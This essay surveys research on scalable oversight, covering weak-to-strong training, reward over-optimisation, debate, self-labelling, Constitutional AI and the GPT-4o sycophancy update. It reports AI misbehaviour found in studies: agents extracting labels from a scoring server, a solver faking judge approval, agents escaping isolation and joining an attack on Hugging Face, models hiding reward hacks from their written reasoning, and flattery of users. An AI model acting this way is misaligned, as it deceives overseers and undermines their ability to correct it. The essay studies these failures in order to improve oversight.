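Jain and colleagues argue that people will remain necessary even if AI raters become better overall, because people may keep some complementary skills, a capable AI rater might sabotage the process, and people are by definition the authority on what people want. One critic disputed the last point, arguing that a committee of people is a physical system, so an AI that predicts it well enough could use the predicted verdict without convening the committee. The critic added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a prediction of one. People's conclusions also depend on what they have read lately and how the question is framed, so there may be no single accurate verdict for better procedures to find.

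The researchers replied that people are still the source of information about human values, even if that information is hard to get, and the critic agreed. The objection does show that people need not judge every case. Reward models already replace most human verdicts with predictions. But those predictions became less accurate as policies changed, and developers discovered this by asking people again. The argument therefore supports regular human checks on new kinds of behaviour, which take much less work than permanently supervising everything.

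### Specialists who only rule answers out

Some questions are too broad for any one expert. A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure it isn't a heart problem. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes using such judgements, in which a specialist says only that one option is wrong.

Such labels can measure a model's accuracy even if nobody knows the right answer to any question. Suppose each question has K options, and the specialist is equally likely to rule out any of the wrong ones. A correct answer from the model never matches the option ruled out, and a wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1). So

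accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × (share of questions on which the model chose the ruled-out option)

If there are four options and the model chooses the ruled-out one 10% of the time, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. Each label is less informative than a full answer, so measuring accuracy equally well in this example takes about four times as many labels. Using these labels could still be worthwhile if full answers require a panel of experts.

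The estimate overstates the model's accuracy if specialists mostly rule out obviously wrong options, because the model would rarely choose those either. To avoid this, specialists would need to judge randomly assigned options, so that they can't pick only the easy ones. The method also needs each wrong answer to fall within somebody's expertise, so it can combine what many people know but can't help with a question that is beyond all of them.

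### When people edit work that is better than their own

A randomised trial at Yale suggests that adding a person can lower the quality of good AI work. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Some worked alone, and the rest could each use one of 13 language models. Experienced people in the same field graded the results out of 7.

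On analysis and writing tasks, access to a model raised people's average grade from 3.5 to 4.3, with no detectable difference between weak and strong models. When the models did the same tasks alone, the weaker ones earned about 3.3 to 3.7 and the strongest about 5 to 6. People with AI help therefore did better than the weak models alone but worse than the strongest ones. They had an incentive to do better, since a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay.

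However, the trial does not directly test human review, because participants used a chatbot to do a task and did not label any training data. Some may have asked for help with only part of the task, in which case they never saw the complete answer they failed to match.

The result is mainly a reason for caution about training on human corrections. If a developer had people edit a strong model's answers and trained the model to copy the edited versions, the model could learn to do worse work. Comparisons may not have this problem, because someone who would make an excellent report worse by editing it may still be able to tell that it is better than a mediocre one. The trial offers some support for this, because the strongest models' work earned higher grades than the professionals' work under the same expert rubric. The rubric could therefore be used to identify quality that most participants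 did not produce.

### When a person still adds information

A person can add information to an AI judge's verdict even if the person is less accurate. Suppose the AI is 60% confident that a sentence is accurate, and a person who is right 71% of the time says it is inaccurate. If their errors are independent, the odds that the sentence is accurate become

(0.60 / 0.40) × (0.29 / 0.71) = 0.61

which is a probability of 38%, so the person's verdict reverses the AI's. If the AI had been 98% confident, the probability would fall only to 95%. And if the person had simply copied the AI's verdict, their agreement would carry no information at all. This is a reason to collect the human verdict before showing people the AI's conclusion.

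People add the most when they have information or expertise that the AI judge lacks. The contractors who planted bugs knew where the bugs were, and a specialist may know a field in which the model is weak. Such cases will become rarer as AI judges improve. If a person is ten percentage points more accurate than the AI judge on 1% of cases, using that person's judgments on those cases raises overall accuracy by only 0.1 points.

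But average accuracy can understate the value of human checks during training, and sending people only the uncertain cases misses the errors the AI is confident about. In Jain and colleagues' best result, about 170 of the 1,918 verdicts were still wrong. Their figures imply that the AI was confident about roughly 125 of these, so no person checked them. A policy trained on these verdicts could learn to produce the false statements that the AI rater confidently accepts. To find such errors, developers would also have to send people a random sample of the cases the AI is confident about.

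## Experiments with a weaker model in the human's place

Tests with human judges are slow and expensive, and they only work on tasks that someone can mark. Many researchers therefore give the human's job to another model, usually one weaker than the model in training. They choose tasks with known answers and use those answers only to measure the result. They can also vary how much weaker the supervisor is by repeating the experiment with a smaller supervising model, which they couldn't do by adjusting a person's competence.

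A small model is an imperfect substitute for a person. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes two differences between these experiments and human supervision of a future system that could make the results look too good. A future model trained on human text will probably be able to predict what a person would say about an answer, mistakes included, so it could learn to repeat those mistakes. A model trained on human text has had much less practice at predicting a small model's mistakes. Today's models have also read many human answers to the kinds of task used in these experiments, but no human text will demonstrate the abilities in which a future system outperforms everyone.

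### How true reward falls while measured reward rises

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labeller with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score as the true reward. This model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the true reward rose at first and then fell.

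To describe the curve, the researchers used the distance d = √KL between the policy and its starting point. KL is the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's answers, which is the quantity that InstructGPT's training penalises. If the system simply picks the highest-scoring of n answers, the true reward is

R = d × (α − β × d)

and with reinforcement learning it is

R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, picking the best of n answers gives the highest true reward, 1.25, at a distance of 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. At a distance of 5, the whole gain has disappeared. This method is unlikely to reach that distance, because it would need about 200 billion answers, but reinforcement learning can move a policy much further.

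With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than guessing. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved results, but training on the same ones four times did not.

In these experiments, a penalty on drift like InstructGPT's did not raise the true reward at any given distance. It only had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. A developer who sees only the measured reward doesn't know when to stop, which is a reason to collect fresh judgements during training. If a developer covers the same distance in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra true reward of β × d × log(k). Going from one round to four would then help as much as going from four to 16. The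 researchers did not test this prediction.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) put a 70-billion-parameter reward model in the human's place and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each M, they recorded the highest true reward reached by optimising against a smaller reward model. This maximum grew in line with √(log M), and the pattern roughly held even when random noise changed a third of the labels.

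This growth is so slow that, by the formula, repeating the gain between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well and gives 150 million. Both numbers are far too large for human raters. But all the comparisons were between answers from the starting model, and the theory behind the formula assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing which answers are good. Developers who choose pairs as training goes on may do better. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human preferences.

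Both experiments treat the judge as right by definition, so they measure only the over-optimisation caused by differences between the judge and an imperfect copy of it. Human labels can also differ from what people really want, which adds a second source of over-optimisation that neither experiment could capture.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Gao and colleagues' simulated human was larger than the reward models that learned from it, so their experiment says little about supervisors who know less than the system in training. Weak-to-strong training addresses that case. A small model learns a task from correct answers and then labels new examples, and a stronger model trains on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, the researchers also train the strong model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

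PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 12/30, or 0.4.

Burns and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in 2023 with models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, students nearly always did better than their supervisors. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the median PGR was about 0.25. It rose to nearly 0.8 when training also encouraged the student to be confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, PGR was almost zero with the weakest supervisors, and it fell as the students got stronger. Training models of intermediate size in sequence, each on labels from the one before, improved the chess results.

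The results were worst on the task closest to RLHF, predicting the human preferences that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. PGR was usually around 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, even when the two models were fairly close in size. It rose to between 0.3 and 0.4 when the researchers both trained the student first on the text of the answers without the preferences and stopped its training when it did best against correct labels. Nobody supervising a superhuman system would have those labels. The researchers measured only the accuracy of the reward models and did not train a policy with them.

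A student can beat its teacher because it already has relevant knowledge from pretraining. A model that has read millions of film reviews can already tell praise from complaint, and a few thousand labels show it that the supervisor wants this distinction. This works even if a quarter of the labels are wrong, as long as the errors follow no pattern the model can easily learn. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains the effect through complementary knowledge. A student that scores 60% alone can reach 75% after learning from a teacher that scores 70%, because each has knowledge the other lacks. An error floor calculated only from the teacher's labels therefore does not apply to such a student.

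The advantage disappears if the student learns to copy the teacher too well. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students agreed less often with their teachers' errors, which is encouraging. But when the gap between the models was large, accuracy on preference data often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the training data once, because the student had begun to learn the teacher's errors. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would perform no better than its teacher, which is a PGR of 0.

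### Agents that searched for better training methods

Preference data remained difficult until AI agents worked on the problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The computing and model use cost about $18,000.

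Each agent had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They had no access to the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. When all the agents began without a direction, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

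One of their methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, estimated how reliable the teacher was on each kind of example and combined its label with the student's prediction accordingly. Suppose the student gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, while the teacher, which is right 65% of the time on such examples, labels B as better. The odds in favour of A become (0.80/0.20) × (0.35/0.65), or 2.15. The student then trains on a label that gives A a 68% chance, which is lower than its original 80% but still favours A.

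The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, one agent ignored the teacher after finding that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. In programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some trained many models with different random settings and kept the one that scored best by luck. Others extracted correct labels from the server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the PGR went up. Limiting submissions stopped this label extraction only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries it considered hacks.

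Even without those entries, 0.97 overstates what a weak supervisor can do alone. The agents needed the server's correct labels to tell good ideas from bad ones, and they consulted the server so often that they were partly fitting the test. Nobody could build such a server for a task beyond every expert. But a developer could find a method on tasks with known answers and then use it on tasks without them, so the tests of transfer matter more than the 0.97 score.

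Those tests gave mixed results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which summarises the study, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. Its programming score was twice that of the methods people had tuned. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made programming performance worse. Anthropic also tried the method with the 0.78 score on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. Performance improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model's own preferences between answers were apparently too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they asked for those preferences too crudely, by having the model choose only A or B without reasoning first.

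Anthropic later reported an experiment in which a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to fix alignment failures in a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on alignment tests, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

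Sonnet 5 chose training data and methods and used tests to find out what worked, so it did not have to judge Opus 4.8's answers one by one. This uses a weak supervisor much more efficiently, but it makes the tests the real training signal, and they will miss any failure that nobody thought to measure. Anthropic acknowledges that the tests only approximate real misalignment and that it did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Across the project's wider experiments, a monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. It probably caught most attempts, because the agents still tended to reveal them in their written reasoning, but future models may not.

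### Training on labels the model gives itself

If the student already knows the answers, it may not need a teacher. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label examples itself and then trained it on those labels. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for the set of labels with the highest score

U = α × P − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, α sets how much weight P gets, and I is the number of contradictions. Suppose the examples are solutions to mathematics problems, each labeled "true" or "false". If the labels match which solutions are correct, the model can infer any one label from the rest, but it can't if they are random. Labeling every solution "true" would also make the labels predictable, but it would create contradictions wherever two solutions to the same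 problem give different answers. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or changes labels one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, so it doesn't get stuck.

The table compares the accuracy of Llama models trained on their own labels with that of the same models trained on labels from outside.

| Task | Model's own labels | Outside labels |
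|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this claim true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |
| Which chat answer is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human raters' labels) |

The blog task is the most relevant to the competence limit, because five human annotators got only 60% of the test examples right. Training on their labels would have left much of the model's ability unused. The chat result is less striking because its answer key was the majority vote of four people, while each human training label came from one person. The model was still predicting what people think, and it predicted the group's opinion better after training on its own labels than after training on individual people's noisy ones.

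The researchers also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model built from 5,000 comparisons that the untrained model had labelled. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and programming. Another Anthropic reward model gave the scores, so people did not confirm the result directly.

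The method fails when people want something the model wouldn't guess. In one test, the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the model did no better than chance. Wen and colleagues therefore still want people to write the principles a model should follow and to check that it interprets them as intended.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of such methods, treats the pretrained model as a guide to which labellings are simple and therefore likely to generalise. This helps to explain why the methods work without labels for the task. Their weakness is that labels that follow what most people believe can be as coherent as labels that follow the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that all the methods it tested did worse when the data had a prominent feature other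 than truth, and that they were often overconfident on questions of value. Earlier tests may have been too optimistic because their data lacked these problems. In real use, people might not notice the failure because they would have no correct labels to compare against. In Anthropic's 2026 study, people tuned four methods, including a simpler form of unsupervised elicitation, and none exceeded a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences.

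### Debates in front of a weaker AI judge

Researchers have also used weak models to judge debates, in which one model argues against another's answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, science and logic. On every type of task, judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single adviser defends an assigned answer. When the debaters could read an article that was hidden from the judge, judges were also more accurate after a debate than when they answered alone. On the other tasks, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. Debate therefore helped judges who lacked information, but there is only weak evidence that it makes up for a lack of ability.

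The study also found that when a single adviser could choose which answer to defend, judges were as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the adviser, judges rejected wrong answers more often. Rewarding a single adviser for persuading the judge would therefore tend to reinforce its existing mistakes, and debate would reduce this effect, though the study did not train the debaters.

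In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues reported an experiment with a weaker model as the judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A Gemini 2.5 model attempted difficult mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether each final answer was correct. In the debate version, the model also played a critic who argued against the solution. The judge voted eight times, and if six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

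Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to write comments that read as if the judge or a critic had already approved the solution. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, both the judge and the solver roughly maintained their accuracy for much longer.

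Debate also raised the solver's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, while training with a program that checked the answers reached 77.3%. The researchers report a PGR of 0.45, or (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63). They set zero at the best result without a critic, whereas Burns and colleagues set it at the supervisor's own accuracy, which is 66.7% here. On the Burns scale, training reached 0.76 with a critic and 0.56 without one. The gain at the peak is modest. It matters more that accuracy did not collapse afterwards, because a developer without correct answers could not tell when the peak had passed.

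These results depended on restricting the critic. In early experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers then limited it to between 50 and 150 words. Against a deliberately weakened judge, the critic often bluffed, for instance by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply helped the judge, though the solver also began to use capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will teach the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They also cite a similar experiment from the same year in which the solver's accuracy improved but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

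### Supervisors that fall further behind

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how quickly oversight weakens as the gap grows, which none of these earlier experiments shows. It used four games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. In Mafia, players had to identify a hidden opponent. In a coding game, the overseer had to notice a flaw another model had planted in a program. In a role-played wargame, it had to stop an AI from escaping, and in a debate, it had to pick the correct side.

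The researchers measured ability in each game with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has rating G and its opponent has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

They then fitted lines that relate these ratings to a model's general ability, measured by how often people prefer its answers on the website Chatbot Arena. A gap of 400 points in general ability means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The researchers estimate that at that gap, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the coding game and 9.4% in the wargame. The debate figure is the least reassuring, because a judge could be right half the time by flipping a coin.

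These estimates already allow for bootstrapping, in which an overseer supervises a slightly stronger model, which then supervises the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed, so two steps with a 70% chance each succeed together only 49% of the time. More steps helped most in games where overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did. In debate, for example, better models were better judges but not more successful debaters. In the coding game, attackers gained more, mainly because stronger models were more likely to plant a flaw that worked, though they were no better at hiding it.

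The percentages do not measure the chance of controlling a real system, because Engels and colleagues told the models to act deceptively and did not use the overseer's verdicts for training, and many of the planted flaws would have been obvious to a person. The study is more useful as a warning that a method can work well when the gap is small and fail when it is large, and that how quickly performance declines varies greatly between tasks.

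### Which findings apply to human supervisors

Over-optimisation is the finding most likely to apply to people, since a similar pattern appeared when students checked a model's programs. The exact curves may differ because people make some of the same mistakes as each other, which the simulated judges by definition did not.

PGR scores are much harder to transfer to human supervisors, because a student that easily avoids copying a small model's random-looking mistakes might still copy a popular misconception. Burns and colleagues suggest testing this by having children around third grade supervise a strong model. If PGR were similar with the children and with a weak AI supervisor, the simulations would be far more convincing.

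Debates may work better with people than with weak models, since people in earlier experiments corrected their false beliefs after a debate and weaker models did not. But the judge's preference for long arguments is a human weakness too. The lawyers also tended to choose longer documents. A critic trained against people would probably learn to exploit this weakness, so developers would need to limit the length of its arguments as well.

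Unsupervised elicitation can draw out factual knowledge that human labels would hide. But people would still have to state their unusual preferences, even to a model that knew far more than they did.

Some of these experiments will matter even if the weaker model is a poor stand-in for a person. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers may use each generation of models to judge the next. A weak AI judge would then be the actual supervisor, and people would mainly need to establish that the first judge was trustworthy and that later ones had not drifted from what people want.

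## What developers do with human feedback in practice

Developers have tended to drop human signals wherever they found something easier to get that worked at least as well. Go is the clearest early case. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol after training on millions of moves by human experts and then playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was trained without any human games. It began with random moves, Science News' *The newest AlphaGo mastered the game with no human input* reports, and after a few days of self-play it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

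AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which looks at a position and gives a probability p for each move and a prediction v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before every move, a search program uses the network to explore about 1,600 continuations and returns a better set of probabilities, π. Once the game ends with result z, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first part corrects the network's prediction of who would win. The second makes the network's choices more like the search's, so a move that the network gave a 10% probability and the search gave 60% becomes more likely next time. The better network then improves the search. DeepMind ran this cycle over 4.9 million games in three days.

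DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted experts' moves more accurately than the self-taught network, but the self-taught network beat it after a day of training. In a blog post quoted by Scientific American, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis wrote that the new method was strong because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

People still supplied the rules of Go, which let the program simulate any game perfectly and determine who had won. The result z requires no human labeling, is always correct, and can't be influenced by flattery. Writing a legal memo or planning an experiment produces no such number, so developers of language models have had to find substitutes.

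### Judging by written principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known form of AI feedback in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They used it to train a model to be harmless without human labels for harmfulness.

Training had two stages. First, a model trained only to be helpful answered requests designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one example, a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommended an app. The researchers had the model criticise its answer using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, then rewrite the answer. The critique was that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and the new answer advised against it. After several rounds of this, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers.

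In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers, and another model, the judge, read a principle and chose the answer that fitted it better. The researchers used the judge's probability as the label. If the judge gave answer A an 80% chance of being better, the reward model learned to score A 1.39 points higher, which is log(0.8/0.2). Judges that reasoned in writing before choosing nearly always gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited these to between 40% and 60%. This capped the target gap for any pair at 0.41 points and stopped the trained model from becoming extreme.

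Human judgement remained in several places. People wrote many of the provoking requests and made all the helpfulness comparisons. The researchers also chose the principles, rather informally by their own account, and changed them after seeing the results. When some models lectured users, the researchers rewrote principles to discourage this. Models trained for too long added the same reassuring phrases to most answers. A person who notices a pattern like this and changes one sentence can alter the labels on many thousands of pairs. This uses human attention very efficiently, but a badly worded sentence can affect just as many labels.

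Anthropic still trains this way, though the list has grown into a long document. The constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026 mostly explains why Anthropic wants certain behaviour, because the company believes a model will handle unforeseen situations better with reasons than with rules alone. Claude models use the document to write training conversations and rank possible answers. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how many of those rankings people check.

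### Rewards that a program can compute

When a program can check a model's answers, training doesn't need a judge to score them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained a pretrained model on problems in mathematics, programming and logic without first showing it any human-written solutions. A program compared each mathematical answer with the correct one and ran each piece of code on tests. A small extra reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning in a marked section before its answer.

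The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the algorithm compared every attempt with the rest of the group:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, and training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Someone therefore has to supply problems the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. DeepSeek's model went from 15.6% to 71.0% on a US competition exam, and it learned to check its own work and try other approaches without being shown examples of either.

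DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was unpleasant to read because it switched between languages. To train DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered accuracy, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result. DeepSeek-R1 made checkable rewards famous, but making it helpful and harmless in general also required reward models trained on preferences, as a substitute for human judgment. DeepSeek used these models for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning because longer training against them had led to reward hacking.

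A checker can also be wrong about what it checks. ExploitGym is a set of tasks in which an AI agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. Its creators estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). When OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks in July 2026, those with impossible ones searched widely for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. This was an evaluation, so the scores were not used to train these agents, but a training task with the same flaw would reward successful cheating, since no honest attempt could score.

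Human feedback added after a model has learned to misbehave may correct the behaviour only in the situations the feedback covers. In one experiment, Anthropic took a model that knew ways to cheat and trained it in real coding environments from the company's production system. The model learned to cheat, and also began to fake good behaviour and attempt sabotage. RLHF on ordinary chat requests then made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

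### Whether human judgement holds learning back

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in 2025 that developers should take the lesson of AlphaGo Zero much further. They criticize what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges an action before anyone has seen its consequences. In a passage reproduced in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because an agent cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They want agents to learn from grounded rewards, which measure what happens in the world.

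The argument leaves room for human feedback. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was good gives a grounded reward, because they are judging the result rather than predicting it from the recipe. Silver and Sutton also suggest that a person could state a goal, such as getting fitter, and a learned function could then choose and combine measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps. Occasional feedback on how satisfied the person is would correct that function, so a little human guidance could direct a lot of learning.

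Judgement given in advance does limit how well an agent can perform. Google DeepMind accepts the same limit for the sake of safety in MONA, its method of approving each step. But calling the ceiling "impenetrable" is too strong for human feedback in general. Atari agents trained on human ratings outplayed their trainers at Bowling, and strong language models have outperformed the weak models that labelled their training data.

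Replacing the judge also leaves open what to measure. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a reply on a personal blog, objects that Silver and Sutton do not explain how human goals would select the rewards, or which signal should win when two conflict. In the fitness example, an agent rewarded for steps has a reason to encourage walking on an injured foot. Adding a measure of pain helps, but somebody still has to decide how much pain a given improvement is worth, which no instrument can determine. A program can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem was worth proving or whether a patient would prefer six more months of life or fewer side effects. For such questions, a person's considered verdict is the best evidence available, though it is noisy and people sometimes change their minds.

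This suggests a division of labour in which models learn skills from automated checkers and people decide what the skills are for. The division is less clear for tasks that involve both, such as writing a research report, where a program can verify the calculations but not the choice of question.

### What raters, experts and users supply now

Current training mixes all these signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several reward signals that the company combines in reinforcement learning. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes the resulting model, but OpenAI did not publish the weights.

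Documents from 2026 still mention outside professionals who create examples and crowd workers who compare answers. Experts inside the companies have a different role, and much of their judgement affects the model only through developers' decisions. At OpenAI, experienced designers spend a lot of time talking to each new model before its release and report whether anything feels wrong, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". An A/B test then gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. A bad report can lead developers to stop a release or change the training, but it does not adjust the model automatically as a reward would.

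OpenAI published the number of contractors, prompts and rankings used for InstructGPT, and Meta published the number of comparisons behind Llama 2. The 2026 documents describe what kinds of people took part but not what share of the training signal came from them, how often they refreshed it or how often they disagreed with the AI judges. The section on model training in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) takes up at most two of the report's more than 90 pages. There is good evidence that people remain involved in training frontier models, but how much they matter is a guess.

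### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This failure is one of the best publicly documented examples of what human feedback can do in a production system.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

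A made-up example shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and the users' signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If users' ratings have a share w of the total weight, the candid answer leads by

0.3 × (1 − w) − 0.5 × w

At a share of 20%, it leads by 0.14 points. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.02 points, a gap that is easy to miss in a table of scores. But with a drift penalty as weak as InstructGPT's, even that gap could multiply the odds of flattery by 2.7.

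OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The model did well on automatic tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. No test required for release measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and the Model Spec discouraged the behaviour. OpenAI gave the automatic tests and the A/B test more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

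By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had just become a reward, and a model trained to earn those ratings will score well on them. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when a user later regrets a decision the model encouraged, but not when the user never finds out that the advice was bad. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026)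 cites a study of real conversations with Claude in which some users' beliefs or actions drifted away from reality while they rated the conversations favourably.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with and without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The episode is still strong evidence against the idea that human feedback becomes safe when there is enough of it. ChatGPT's users supplied far more judgements than any team of raters could, but a few people with a clear idea of how the model should behave judged it more accurately. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns like theirs block a release even when the measurements look good, and to test for sycophancy before launching a model.

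### The penalty that hid the shortcuts

People who supervise reasoning models often rely on the text a model writes before it answers, which may show that the model plans to cheat. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally penalized written reasoning, which destroyed some of this evidence.

The fullest figures come from a passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly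 constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the first run.

If the signs in the solutions track the real number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A supervisor who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had dropped by more than half.

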